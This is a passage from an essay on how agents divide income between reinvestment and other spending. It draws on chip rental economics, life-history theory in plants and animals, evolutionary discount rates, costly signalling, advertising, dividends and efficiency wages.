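Rental prices in 2026 have been better for owners than this suggests. Jeong (2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24, reported that the H100, released in 2022, rented for $3.28 an hour in early September, up 22% in a month. Companies that could not get enough new chips were renting old ones. But prices are hard to measure. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave a median advertised price of $3.53, nearly 30% above the transaction price. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand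 Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply.

A B200 and its share of the server cost about $75,000, and the chip rented for $6.75 an hour in early September. If customers rent it 80% of the time, it brings in about $47,000 a year, or 63% of its cost. If electricity, buildings and staff take a third of that, the remaining 42% can cover 5% interest and a loss of value of up to 37% a year. Under the purchase condition, the B200 was therefore worth buying if it loses value as slowly as the A100, but not if it loses value as fast as the V100.

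### Reasons to buy early

A competitor can remove the benefit of waiting. In the data centre example, if there is a 50% chance that a competitor will take the market during the year, waiting is worth about $18 million instead of $36 million, and building now is better.

A company that is first can also earn back what it spent on equipment before the equipment becomes obsolete. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge extra when their models reach a new level of performance, until competition drives the price down. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) finds that the revenues and profits of a new data centre typically exceed the initial outlay after a few quarters. If the profits alone covered the outlay plus interest within a year, the purchase would pay even if the equipment were worthless by then.

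Some knowledge comes only from building things. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to make an aircraft fell by about 20% each time total production doubled. A firm that waits for cheaper equipment may lack the experience to use it well. But what one group learns often spreads to others. Cao and colleagues developed software that made old V100 chips useful, then published their method, so someone who copies them now can pay $60 a chip instead of about $200.

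Chip prices fall partly because some buyers don't wait. Chip makers use the sales of one generation to pay for developing the next, so if everyone waited, prices would fall more slowly. Existing machines would also become scarce, and their rents would rise until buying was profitable again. For the same reason, rents tend to rise enough to compensate investors for the obsolescence they foresee, so those who lose money are mainly those who underestimate it.

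### Waiting is still saving

An agent that waits to buy machines keeps its income in bonds, land or other assets, which earn a return until machines become worth buying. (The bonds pay interest only if someone else can use the borrowed money productively in the meantime.) Because the agent consumes nothing while it waits, its reinvestment rate in the growth equation is still 1.

In a hypothetical example, three agents start with equal wealth. For five years, machines earn 40% of their price annually, wear out at 5% a year and fall in price by 40% a year, so their annual return is −5%. Bonds pay 5% a year. A hasty reinvestor buys machines anyway and ends with 78% of its starting wealth. A patient reinvestor keeps everything in bonds and ends with 128%. A patient consumer also buys bonds but spends a fifth of the interest, and ends with 122%.

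Then the fall in machine prices slows to 5% a year, the return on machines rises to 30%, and all three buy them. The hasty reinvestor overtakes the consumer seven and a half years later but never catches the patient reinvestor, who remains about 65% richer. If the hasty reinvestor made the same mistake with every new technology, rapid obsolescence could hold it back for longer. But Trammell and Patel's forecast assumes that the best AI advisers make all investment decisions, which should make such mistakes rarer.

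The consumer falls behind the patient reinvestor by one percentage point a year while waiting to buy and by six points a year after buying.

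## Why organisms do not put everything into reproduction

Natural selection has favoured whatever multiplies fastest for billions of years, yet most organisms do not spend everything they have on reproduction, which suggests that maximal reinvestment does not always win. Many trees keep adding wood for decades after they first set seed, most birds can raise more chicks than they naturally have, and desert plants leave seeds dormant in the soil during years when they could have sprouted.

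Life-history theory tries to explain this by studying how organisms divide limited resources between growth, survival and offspring. Biologists call the fraction that goes to current reproduction "reproductive effort". The theory is mostly about when natural selection favors an effort of 100%.

### Cole's paradox

In 1954 the ecologist LaMont Cole compared an annual plant, which reproduces once and dies, with a perennial that reproduces every year and never dies. If the perennial has 10 offspring a year, there are 11 plants after one year for every original one, because the parent is still alive. An annual that has 11 offspring and dies also leaves 11 plants. Cole concluded that becoming a perennial was "exactly equivalent to adding one individual to the average litter size" (quoted in Gleeson 1987, *Fitness, Reproductive Value, and Cole's Result*).

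Most species breed repeatedly. This became known as Cole's paradox, because making one more seed looks much easier than living for ever, so nearly every species should breed once and die. According to Blomquist (2007), in *Population Regulation and the Life History Studies of LaMont Cole*, Cole had a different question in mind. He thought life histories served the stability of whole populations, and wanted to show how the value of repeated breeding depends on the age at which breeding starts. If both plants in the example first reproduced at age 10, the one that dies after breeding would need about 34 offspring, instead of 11, to keep up.

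Cole's model also left out early death. Charnov and Schaffer (1973), in *Life history consequences of natural selection*, put it back in. Let c be the chance that a seed survives its first year and p the chance that an adult survives from one year to the next. Each year, the two populations multiply by

annual: c × (annual's offspring)

perennial: c × (perennial's offspring) + p

The annual and the perennial grow at the same rate when the annual has p/c more offspring than the perennial, where p is the fraction of adults that survive and c is the fraction of seeds that do. Cole had implicitly set both to 1, so the annual needed only one more. If 80% of adults survive but only 10% of seeds do, the annual needs eight more because most of its seeds die.

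The eight extra offspring an annual needs to match a perennial matter less when the population is growing fast, because the parent's survival then adds relatively little. With these survival rates, a perennial with 2 offspring a year just maintains its numbers, and an annual would need 10, five times as many, to do the same. If the perennial has 50 offspring a year, its population grows almost sixfold annually, and the annual needs 58 to match it, only 16% more.

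### Two lobelias on Mount Kenya

Young, a botanist who followed giant lobelias on Mount Kenya for eight years, tested this kind of reasoning in the field. *Evolution of semelparity in Mount Kenya lobelias* (Young, 1990) compared two related species that both take an estimated 40 to 60 years to reach flowering size. *Lobelia telekii* grows on dry slopes. It turns its entire stem and root system into a flower spike, sometimes more than three metres long, and dies. *Lobelia keniensis* grows in wetter ground and usually has several rosettes, of which only the flowering one dies.

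Young's version of the rule allows for years between flowerings. In a population of steady size, a plant that flowers once and dies must produce

1 / (1 − pⁿ)

times as many seeds as the other kind produces at each flowering, where n is the number of years between flowerings. At a wetter site, 98.8% of adult *L. keniensis* survived each year and flowered about every 7 years, so a plant that died after flowering would need about 12 times as many seeds. At a drier site, 98.4% survived and flowered about every 14 years, which lowers the requirement to about five times.

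The *L. telekii* spikes that Young sampled held an average of about 480,000 seeds, roughly twice as many as the *L. keniensis* spikes. That difference is too small for selection to favour dying after one flowering at either site. At a third, very dry site, where 97.2% of adults survived each year, a twofold difference would be enough if adults flowered less than about once every 24 years. Young concluded that the driest places favour reproducing only once because plants there flower so rarely, and so often die before flowering again, that they do not benefit from saving resources for a future flowering.

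### Crowding

Crowding can kill seedlings while sparing adults, because a full meadow has few openings for seedlings and each adult already occupies a space. If adult survival stays at 80% while seedling survival falls from 50% to 5%, the number of extra offspring an annual needs to match a perennial rises from 1.6 to 16.

A general theory developed by ecologists in the 1960s and 1970s held that frequently disturbed places favour organisms that breed early, have many small young and die, while stable, crowded places favour those that breed later and repeatedly. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez (2026) report in *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals* that in some later models, the best reproductive effort depends on whether crowding reduces births, the survival of the young or the survival of adults. In one model, crowding that kills more and more of the young can even favour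 breeding once.

Breeding once may also help a lineage adapt. Zeineddine and Jansen (2009) find in *To Age, to Die* that traits can evolve faster in populations whose members breed only once, an advantage when conditions keep changing in the same direction.

### How the best effort depends on the curves

Cole, Charnov and Schaffer compared two extremes, but an organism can also put part of its resources into breeding and keep the rest. In 1970 Madhav Gadgil and William Bossert asked what level of reproductive effort is best at each age. They drew one curve for the offspring gained at each level of effort and another for the resulting loss in survival, growth and future breeding. The best effort is where the gain exceeds the loss by the most.

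A moderate effort can be best if gains level off, perhaps because a sixth chick gets less food than the first. It can also be best if a little effort barely reduces the parent's survival and future breeding, but more effort reduces them steeply. If gains accelerate instead, or if the first bit of effort does most of the harm, the best choice is usually either to skip breeding this year or to put everything into one fatal breeding attempt.

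A teaching model in *Life History Trade-Offs* (2020) makes it possible to put numbers on this. Let E be reproductive effort, from 0 to 1. Suppose offspring numbers rise in proportion to effort, a parent that does not breed has a 90% chance of surviving the year, and the chance falls with the square of effort. If F is the number of surviving offspring at full effort, the population multiplies each year by

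E·F + 0.9·(1 − E²)

| Surviving offspring at full effort | Best effort | Yearly growth at best effort | Yearly growth at full effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 33% | 0% | −40% |
| 1.2 | 67% | 30% | 20% |
| 1.8 | 100% | 80% | 80% |

A parent should hold back most of its resources when its young do badly and nothing when they do well enough. If survival instead fell with the square root of effort, so that the first 25% of effort halved the parent's chance of surviving, no intermediate effort would be best.

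Real gain curves are hard to interpret. Pollinators seemed to prefer the taller flower spikes of yuccas and agaves that flower once and die, which suggested accelerating gains. But experiments showed that resources, not pollinators, usually limited their fruit production. In *L. telekii*, plants with spikes twice as long had about four times as many seeds, but plants with longer spikes also tended to grow in wetter soil. Young found no support for the theory that accelerating gains explain why this species dies after flowering.

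If the trade-off is linear, so that each unit of energy adds a fixed amount of either growth or seed, a plant does best to grow without reproducing, then put everything into seeds and die. It is like a saver who reinvests everything for 200 years in order to consume later. Wenk and Falster (2015), in *Quantifying and understanding reproductive allocation schedules in plants*, note that changing growth or survival rates in models with linear trade-offs shifts when the plant should switch to reproduction but never makes a gradual switch better.

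Only about a hundred tree species and a few other long-lived plants put everything into reproduction at once. Gradual reproduction works better if the environment varies unpredictably or some investment brings diminishing returns. In one cactus, for example, insects destroy a larger share of the flowers when the plant puts more into flowering. Wenk and Falster found 34 studies that measured some part of how perennial plants divide their energy. The maximum share going to reproduction ranged from 10% to 100%, and shorter-lived species tended to start with a higher share and reach their maximum sooner.

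### Future offspring and disposable bodies

In the 1960s the biologist George Williams argued that a parent's current effort should depend on how much breeding it still has ahead. Suppose a bird that survives this year can expect to raise 10 more young. If feeding an extra chick lowers the parent's chance of survival by 5 percentage points, the parent loses an average of 0.5 future young, so the chick is worth raising. If it lowers survival by 15 points, the parent loses 1.5 future young, more than the one chick it gains. An old bird that can expect only two more young should accept the same 15-point risk, because it loses an average of only 0.3.

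Williams therefore predicted that longer-lived species would put less effort into each breeding season. Charnov (2005), in *Reproductive effort is inversely proportional to average adult life span*, predicted more exactly that if one species' adults live twice as long as another's, its reproductive effort should be half as great.

Thomas Kirkwood's 1977 disposable soma theory applies similar reasoning to ageing. The soma is the body apart from the eggs and sperm. Repairing it uses energy that could go into offspring, and the repairs are wasted if a predator kills the animal. An animal with a 30% yearly risk of death from outside causes has less than a 3% chance of lasting ten years, so it gains almost nothing by keeping its body in good condition for that long. At a 5% yearly risk, the chance is 60%, and repair is much more worthwhile.

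The theory predicts that bodies decay faster when organisms put more resources into breeding. As predicted, strains of White Leghorn hens that lay many eggs early in life decline faster, according to the University of Texas' *Optimal Reproductive Tactics*. Laboratory flies and worms fit the prediction less well, because several mutations and treatments lengthen their lives without reducing the number of offspring, and some increase it. Simons, Sebire and colleagues (2021) add in *Androgen Elevation Accelerates Reproductive Senescence in Three-Spined Stickleback* that longer life without fewer offspring may occur only in laboratories, where food is plentiful and life is safe.

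### Seeds that wait for a better year

Bad years give organisms another reason to hold something back. In 1966 Dan Cohen analysed what fraction of its seeds a desert annual should germinate each year when it cannot predict rain. Suppose half of all years are good and half are bad. Each germinated seed yields four new seeds in a good year and dies without reproducing in a bad one. A dormant seed has a 90% chance of surviving either kind of year.

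If a fraction G of the seeds germinates, the number of seeds multiplies by 4G + 0.9·(1 − G) in a good year and by 0.9·(1 − G) in a bad one. Because growth compounds, the long-run rate is the square root of the product of these two factors, not their average.

| Seeds that germinate | Average of good and bad years | Long-run growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −10% | −10% |
| 10% | +1% | −1% |
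| 35% | +29% | +8% |
| 60% | +56% | −0.3% |
| 90% | +89% | −42% |
| All | +100% | Extinction |

Germinating every seed gives the highest average yield, a doubling each year, but the first bad year kills the whole line, which has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting ten years. Germinating about 35% gives the best long-run growth, although it sacrifices most of the average yield. Biologists call this trade-off "bet-hedging". The Kelly criterion for sizing bets uses the same mathematics.

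Desert annuals behave roughly like this, with lower germination where rain has been scarcer or less reliable. Brown and Venable observed in the 1980s that seeds resist most of the hazards that kill growing plants, which makes them well suited to waiting. Perennials and long-lived animals hedge through adults that can survive a year when all the young die and then breed again. A population whose members breed only once and that keeps no dormant seeds or eggs may disappear in such a year.

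### What happens when parents work harder

The most direct way to test whether breeding shortens parents' lives is to give them extra young. Most such experiments on birds last only one season. Boonekamp, Bauch and Verhulst (2020), in *Experimentally increased brood size accelerates actuarial senescence and increases subsequent reproductive effort*, continued theirs throughout the birds' breeding lives. From 2005 to 2016 they moved nestlings between the nests of wild jackdaws near Groningen in the Netherlands, leaving some parents with two more nestlings than they had hatched and others with two fewer. Each bird received the same treatment every year it returned.

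In the survival analysis of 320 birds, 69% of parents survived the first year, whether their broods had been enlarged or reduced. After that, the risk of death rose faster with age among parents with enlarged broods. Their life expectancy from the start of the experiment was 3.8 years, compared with 4.7 for parents with reduced broods. In later seasons, the parents with enlarged broods also laid larger eggs and kept more of their nestlings alive than expected from the other group's record. Boonekamp and colleagues interpret this as support for Williams's prediction, with the birds putting more effort into reproduction because they had fewer years left to live.

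This is good evidence that hard work shortens jackdaws' lives, but weaker evidence that it reduces the total number of young they raise. Shortly before the young left the nest, enlarged broods still averaged 2.9 young and reduced broods 1.5. Multiplying these figures by the parents' life expectancy gives about 11 young for parents of enlarged broods and 7 for parents of reduced broods. Enlarging the broods may also have harmed the young, since chicks in enlarged broods generally grow less. The experiment had no group with normal broods, so it cannot show whether the natural brood size is best.

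Other studies have found smaller costs or none. Simons and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 29 studies in which greater parental effort was associated with survival only in males, and the effects were small. One reason may be that a single hard season does little harm. Changing jackdaws' broods for only one year had no detectable effect on their survival.

Food and shelter may matter too. In *Female reproduction bears no survival cost in captivity for gray mouse lemurs*, Landes, Henry and colleagues (2019) analysed 16 years of records on 271 captive females of this small primate. Females that put more into breeding were more likely to survive until the next breeding season, even after adjustments for body mass, family line and other differences. The lemurs had plenty of food, no predators and veterinary care when sick. An animal with enough resources for both breeding and maintenance does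 not have to choose between them. The records are less informative than an experiment because the keepers tended not to breed very thin or overweight females, although the researchers tried to correct for this.

Breeding sometimes harms wild animals only in bad years. It lowered the survival of Soay sheep, for example, only in severe conditions or during outbreaks of disease. *Survival costs of reproduction are independent of energy costs in a seabird* (Barracho, Hatch and colleagues, 2024) followed pelagic cormorants in Alaska for 16 years and found that successful breeders survived less well than other birds after only one of the breeding seasons. Trackers on males feeding chicks showed that greater energy use that year did not explain the difference. The theory requires breeding to reduce later survival or reproduction, but the evidence does not support a fixed loss of energy or years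 of life.

### Animals that do spend everything

Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez found reports of about 5,000 animal species that breed once and die, which biologists call semelparous. That is 0.5% of the million animal species that scientists have named. It is probably an undercount. For example, published lists name 30 semelparous fish, but one estimate implies about 2,700.

Pacific salmon are the best-known case of putting everything into one breeding attempt. Their journey upstream is so exhausting and dangerous that a fish that saved energy for a second trip would probably not live to make it. In the salmon family, species that breed only once use more than 70% of their energy reserves in breeding, while those that breed repeatedly use less than 60%. One wolf spider species is an even clearer case. A mother must open her sealed burrow to release her young, and wasps then kill more than 99%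 of mothers.

Researchers have proposed explanations for semelparity in about 1,020 species. For 96% of them, the explanation is that adults were unlikely to survive after breeding anyway. That figure depends mostly on octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, which make up about 930 of the species and are all covered by a single hypothesis that nobody has tested across the group. Among the other 87 species, the share is 54%.

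In many of the rest, only the males breed once. Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, mate for up to 14 hours at a time during a short season and then die as stress hormones destroy their immune systems. The females live in the same places and can survive to breed again, so outside dangers cannot explain the difference. Competition between males probably explains it. A male that holds back fathers fewer young than one that doesn't, so selection favours putting everything into reproduction.

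### What carries over to wealth

Few of these organisms consume anything in the economic sense. A tree that adds wood, a bird that maintains its weight and a plant with dormant seeds all preserve the means to reproduce later. In the growth equation, they reinvest all of their income, dividing it between making new copies and keeping the existing one going. Wenk and Falster measure reproductive effort as a fraction of the energy left after a plant has replaced its lost leaves and other tissue, much as the return r is what remains after depreciation.

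A company faces the same choice when it decides whether to repair old machines or buy new ones. Suppose a new machine costs $10,000, and a $1,000 overhaul saves an old one from being scrapped. Then $10,000 can save ten old machines or buy one new one. An owner who always bought new machines would end up with fewer of them in total, despite reinvesting everything.

Life-history theory is therefore more an argument against maximal expansion than against maximal saving. Suppose three farmers start with the same number of Cohen's seeds. The first plants everything each year. The second plants 35% and stores the rest. The third does the same, but eats 5% of all the seeds at the end of each year. The first farmer is ruined in the first bad year, so a farmer who eats some seeds can outlast one who plants everything. But the second farmer's stock grows by 8% a year and the third's by only 2%, so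 after about 90 years the second has 99% of the seeds those two hold.

Some of the reasons that organisms hold back are weaker for owners of wealth. A bird that dies loses all its future breeding, but an investor can own parts of a thousand companies and lose little when one fails. Dormant seeds in the example die off at 10% a year, whereas money held in bonds can earn interest. Both advantages let investors invest a larger share of their wealth than a plant could safely put into seedlings. A war or a collapse of the legal system could still damage every investment at once, as a drought can kill every seedling.

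Crowding has a closer economic parallel in saturated markets, where a company may do better to defend its existing shops than to open another. But the company's owner can invest elsewhere, while a tree in a full forest can reproduce elsewhere only if its seeds travel.

Biology also gives little reason to expect that consumption will survive selection. Selection tends to eliminate any habit of using up resources in ways that never help an organism or its relatives leave descendants. Even ornaments that look wasteful, such as the peacock's tail, help to win mates.

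### Why evolution made people impatient

Several economists and anthropologists have asked how much patience natural selection should have given people. In 1990 Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart modelled family lines competing for limited resources, and argued that selection would favour the lines whose saving and work best supported their numbers. In 1994 Alan Rogers used the genetic reasoning that underlies Robin Hanson's argument about charitable funds to derive a long-run discount rate of about 2% a year.

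Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson, in work published in 2007 and 2009, derived a different rule. When each person's risk of death is independent of everyone else's, selection favours a discount rate of

population growth rate + death rate

Having a child later is worth less because the child will be a smaller part of a larger population, and because the parent may die first. If a population grows by 0.5% a year and 1.5% of adults die each year, people should discount the future at 2% a year. Disasters that threaten everyone at once raise the rate above this sum.

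These are theories about the conditions in which humans evolved, and people often discount the future by much more than 2% a year. By Robson and Samuelson's reasoning, a fund managed only to maximize its share of the world's wealth would discount future wealth at the growth rate of total wealth plus its yearly risk of being destroyed.

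## Signals, payouts and other spending that helps an agent compete

Like peacocks, people sometimes gain by spending on display. A company that pays a celebrity to appear in a commercial, or a merchant who gives a banquet, gets no machine for the money. But if the spending brings in enough customers or allies, their wealth can grow faster than if they had bought machines.

### Spending that pays for itself

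Let x be the fraction of income that an agent spends in this way, and r(x) the return it earns as a result. If the agent reinvests the rest, its wealth grows at

g = (1 − x)·r(x)

Suppose r(x) = 0.2 + 0.2·√x. The square root means that the first dollars do the most good.

| Share of income spent | Return | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 20% | 20% |
| 1% | 22% | 21.8% |
| 11.1% (one ninth) | 26.7% | 23.7% |
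| 25% | 30% | 22.5% |
| 38.2% | 32.4% | 20% |
| 50% | 34.1% | 17.1% |

The agent grows fastest when it spends one ninth of its income. If it starts with the same wealth as a pure reinvestor, which puts everything into machines, it holds 99% of their combined wealth after 124 years.

The result depends on how strongly returns respond to such spending. Spending 1% of income speeds growth only if it raises the return by slightly more than 1%, in this case from 20% to more than 20.2%. If the return were 0.2 + 0.1·x, where x is the share of income spent, an agent that spent 10% of its income would earn 21% but grow by only 18.9%.

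The burden of this spending also depends on the agent's income. A $100,000 advertising campaign takes 10% of a $1 million income but 0.01% of a $1 billion income. If the spending needed to compete stays fixed while fortunes grow, the winner gradually comes to resemble a pure reinvestor. But social expectations may rise with wealth, as they did in the leisured upper class that Thorstein Veblen described in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899).

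### Feasts and diplomas

Veblen called spending that displays wealth "conspicuous consumption". In his account, expensive food, clothes and servants bring a gentleman respect because poorer people cannot afford them, and consuming too little marks him as inferior. Once he is rich enough, he cannot consume enough by himself to show his wealth, so he gives presents and holds feasts. His rivals then help to consume his wealth and see how much of it he has.

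In 1973 the economist Michael Spence worked out when an expense can reveal something observers cannot see. David Autor's lecture note *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling* illustrates the model with two kinds of worker. Able workers produce 2 units and the others 1. Employers cannot tell them apart, and education doesn't make either kind more productive. A year of education costs able workers half a unit, perhaps because studying is easier for them, and the others a full unit.

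Now suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least S years of education and 1 to everyone else. Education gains a worker 1 unit of pay, so it separates the two groups if

cost to an able worker < gain in pay < cost to a less able worker

or S/2 < 1 < S. Any requirement between one and two years works. Able workers meet it, the others don't bother, and employers get exactly the productivity they pay for. They have no reason to change the rule, even if they know that the education is useless.

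The education is still a waste for the group as a whole. If half the workers are able and nobody studies, employers pay everyone the average of 1.5. With a requirement of a year and a half, able workers earn 2 but spend 0.75 on education, which leaves them with 1.25. The others earn 1. Everyone is worse off, yet an able worker who refused to study would be left with only 1. (Real signals may do some good by helping employers put people in suitable jobs, which the example leaves out.)

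### The handicap principle and its critics

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a similar explanation for ornaments such as the peacock's tail. He argued that a male with a burdensome tail proves his quality by surviving despite it. He later extended this "handicap principle" to all honest signals, which he held are reliable because they are wasteful.

Other biologists doubted that Zahavi's idea worked until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990. Males in the model differ in a quality that females cannot see, and each chooses how much to advertise. Grafen showed that advertising can honestly reveal quality if a small increase in it harms a low-quality male more than a high-quality one. He concluded that this vindicated Zahavi, and most biologists agreed.

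Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that Grafen misread his own result. In his model, as in Spence's, signals are honest because signalling is a greater burden for poor signallers than for good ones. Each male advertises as much as benefits him, so none of his advertising is wasteful from his point of view. Grafen's males also lose fitness by advertising only because he assumed that the worst of them lose none.

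Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, give a general proof for animals that signal in order to obtain a resource, such as chicks begging for food. Let B(z) be the benefit that a signaller of quality q gets from an amount z of the resource, and let z* be the amount that the receiver would choose to give if it knew q. When benefits and costs add up, signalling is honest if its direct effect on the signaller is

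T(q, z) = D(q) − B′(z*)·(z − z*) − (½·B″(z*) + ε)·(z − z*)² + …

where ε is positive. The second term cancels the gain from asking for slightly more than z*, and the third ensures that asking for more or less than z* leaves the signaller worse off. The first term, D(q), is what an honest signaller pays or gains by signalling. Because it does not affect the other two terms, it can be a cost, zero or even a benefit. Models that multiply benefits and costs lack this neat separation, but they also allow honest signals that cost nothing.

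The same is true of Spence's model. If a diploma cost able workers nothing and everyone else 1.5 units, it would separate the two groups perfectly without waste.

In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) tested the theory on 196 students in Budapest. Some students played signallers of high or low quality, and others decided whether to give them a resource worth 1,200 forints. In one set of treatments, switching to the stronger signal cost high-quality signallers an extra 200 forints and low-quality ones an extra 1,500. A low-quality signaller who bluffed successfully therefore lost 300 forints, while an honest high-quality signaller gained 1,000. The researchers separately varied whether the strong signal cost high-quality signallers 100 forints, cost them nothing or paid them 100. The difference between the two types in the extra cost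 of switching affected honesty much more than the cost of the signal, and honesty was very high even when high-quality signallers earned money from the strong signal.

Evidence from animals also gives little support to the idea that honest signals must be a burden. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues cite studies in which peacocks' trains did not hinder movement and birds with longer trains took off faster. These findings mean that an agent has no reason to spend heavily on a signal if it can prove the same thing for less, though they don't show that heavy spending never works.

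### What signals buy

A display raises an agent's growth only if it brings in something that raises income, and winning mates may not raise income. In the model of *Sexual selection, conspicuous consumption and economic growth*, men who display their wealth have more children, so the habit spreads. They pay for the display by working more, which raises economic output. But a man who spends his extra earnings on display does not accumulate them, and having more children divides whatever is left among more heirs.

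Spending on a respectable appearance can raise growth more directly by attracting business partners and lenders. Suppose an agent earns 20% on what it invests. If it borrows as much as it already has at 8%, the return on its own money rises to 32%, before any losses. If a respectable appearance were the only way to get the loan, the agent could spend up to 37.5% of its income on it and grow at least as fast as it would without the loan, because reinvesting the other 62.5% would still give 20% growth.

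A signal can defeat its purpose if the burden of producing it falls on the receiver. Penn and Számadó describe a model by Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson in which females care about how healthy a male is after he has produced his ornament. Honest signalling was possible only if the females did not bear the burden of the ornament. Lenders have a similar reason to prefer a borrower who still has the money to one who has just spent it on a feast.

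Display also becomes wasteful when only relative spending matters. Suppose each of many identical firms earns

r = 0.2 + 0.2·√x − 0.2·√X

where x is the firm's own spending on display and X is its competitors'. Each firm does best by matching the others at about 17% of income. Their efforts cancel out, so every firm still earns 20% and grows by only 16.6%. If none of them spent anything, all would grow by 20%. But a firm that stopped alone would see its return fall to 11.7%, and even if it reinvested everything, it would fall behind by almost five points a year.

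In extreme cases, people display wealth by destroying it. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of property. A chief who didn't take part would have kept more property but might have lost the contest for rank. Whether he fell behind economically would depend on how much rank affected his income.

### Advertising that contains no information

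In the 1970s the economist Phillip Nelson suggested that an advertisement can show that a product is good even if it contains no information about the product. Milgrom and Roberts (1984) formalized this idea in *Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality*. In their model, a firm can signal the quality of a new product through both its introductory price and its advertising. The argument depends on repeat purchases.

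A new restaurant might spend $40,000 on an advertising campaign that attracts a crowd of first-time customers. Their first visits bring in $30,000 of profit before the cost of the campaign. If the food is good, many return, and that total rises to $100,000. The campaign is therefore profitable only if the food is good. Customers who understand this can trust a restaurant that has visibly spent a lot on advertising, whatever the advertisements contain.

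If the good restaurant were likely to close before its customers returned, the campaign might not be profitable for it either. Lai and Ng (2023), in *Does Competition Increase Advertising?*, added this risk to Milgrom and Roberts's model and found that it can raise or lower advertising. They suggest this explains the mixed evidence on how competition affects advertising.

Bagwell and Ramey modeled markets that a new competitor might enter and did not find the purely wasteful advertising that Milgrom and Roberts found. In *Look How Little I'm Advertising!*, Bagwell and Overgaard (2005) left out repeat purchases and let advertising increase demand directly. In their model, a high-quality firm charges more and advertises less than it would if customers already knew its quality.

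In a field experiment in 13 Asian cities, researchers showed users of a restaurant search app the same advertisements but told only some of them that the restaurants had paid for the listings. Telling users this increased calls to the restaurants by 77%. The experiment isolates the signalling effect of paying to advertise, but more calls do not necessarily mean more profit or faster growth.

### Why companies pay dividends

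Dividends puzzled economists because shareholders in many countries paid more tax on them than on gains from rising share prices. A company could apparently have saved its owners money by keeping its profits.

In 1979 Sudipto Bhattacharya argued that dividends are a credible signal because they are expensive. A company that commits to high dividends and then earns too little to cover them must raise money on bad terms, so only companies that expect good earnings make the commitment. In Merton Miller and Kevin Rock's 1985 model, managers know more than investors about current earnings. Companies pay higher dividends than they otherwise would to show that earnings are good, and therefore invest too little.

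Two other theories treat dividends as a way to control managers. Frank Easterbrook suggested in 1984 that companies that pay out their cash have to keep raising more from investors, who examine the company each time. Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers tend to waste "free cash flow", the money left over after a company has funded all its worthwhile projects. He thought debt restrained managers better than dividends because a company can cut its dividend more easily than it can skip an interest payment.

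Suppose a company can invest 60% of its profit at a 12% return, but its managers would put the rest into pet projects that earn 2%. If it retains everything, it earns an average of 8%. If it pays out the other 40% and its owners invest that money elsewhere at 8%, the average rises to 10.4%. The owners gain only if they reinvest the dividend, because the good projects alone earn 7.2% of the original profit, less than the 8% from retaining everything.

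Dividends that signal quality follow the same logic. Suppose a $2 million dividend persuades investors to lend the company $5 million at 8%. If the company invests the loan at 20%, it gains $600,000 a year. Owners who reinvest the dividend lose only the tax on it, or $400,000 at a 20% rate, while owners who spend it also give up the income that the other $1.6 million would have earned. An owner who runs the company alone and needs no outside money doesn't need to pay the dividend, and so avoids even the tax. Dutta and Radner's result that payouts raise the risk of bankruptcy gives such an owner another reason to retain profit.

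### Do payouts predict success?

The evidence that dividends predict higher earnings is weak. Shlomo Benartzi, Roni Michaely and Richard Thaler reported in 1997 that American companies that raised their dividends had usually already increased their earnings, and that their earnings did not grow unusually fast over the next two years. Companies that cut their dividends tended to recover. In 2001 Doron Nissim and Amir Ziv adjusted for the tendency of earnings to return to normal and concluded that dividends do predict earnings. In 2005 Benartzi, Michaely and Thaler, with Gustavo Grullon, found that the link disappeared under a more flexible adjustment.

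Dividends seem to reveal more about risk. Grullon, Michaely and Bhaskaran Swaminathan found in 2002 that companies became less risky and less profitable after raising their dividends. The lower risk should reduce the return that investors demand. The simplest explanation is that the companies had matured and had fewer good projects. In that case, a young company could not make its capital cheaper merely by copying their dividends.

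Robert Arnott and Clifford Asness studied more than a century of data on the American stock market as a whole and found that earnings grew faster in the decade after companies had paid out a larger share of their profits. This fits Jensen's view that managers waste retained cash. But companies avoid cutting dividends, so payouts are also a large share of profits when earnings are low and about to recover. Arnott and Asness tried to rule out that explanation, but evidence about an entire market cannot show that a company would grow faster if it alone paid out more.

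### Higher wages, food and spare capacity

Companies sometimes pay workers more than they need to. Economists call this an efficiency wage if the extra pay increases profit. It may attract better applicants, discourage shirking or persuade workers to stay. In 1982 George Akerlof added that workers may treat generous pay as a gift and reciprocate by working harder.

Suppose a company has 100 workers who earn $50,000 each and all leave within a year. If each replacement costs $20,000 to recruit and train, the company spends $2 million a year on turnover. A 10% raise would cost $500,000, so it would pay for itself if it cut turnover by a quarter.

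The best-known example is Henry Ford, who roughly doubled the pay of most of his workers to $5 a day in 1914. Annual staff turnover at his company fell from about 370% in 1913 to 54% in 1914. A recession and new limits on foremen's power to dismiss workers probably contributed to the drop.

Gratitude may not last. In a 2006 experiment, Uri Gneezy and John List hired students to enter library records for $12 an hour, then unexpectedly paid some of them $20 an hour instead. These students worked about a quarter faster than the others for the first 90 minutes, but no faster after that.

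Higher pay can also improve very poor workers' physical ability to work, as Harvey Leibenstein argued in 1957. In a trial among cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, the economist Heather Schofield found that an extra 700 calories a day for five weeks increased drivers' work and income by about 10%. But an employer might not keep such a gain, because a healthier worker can leave for a better job.

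Spare capacity can raise growth by giving a company room to experiment. Suppose one company reinvests everything at a 20% return. Another spends 5% of its income on experiments and reinvests the rest. The experiments raise its return by 1% of its current level each year, so 20% becomes 20.2% after the first year. The second company initially grows at 19%. It overtakes the first company's growth rate after about five years and its wealth after about ten.

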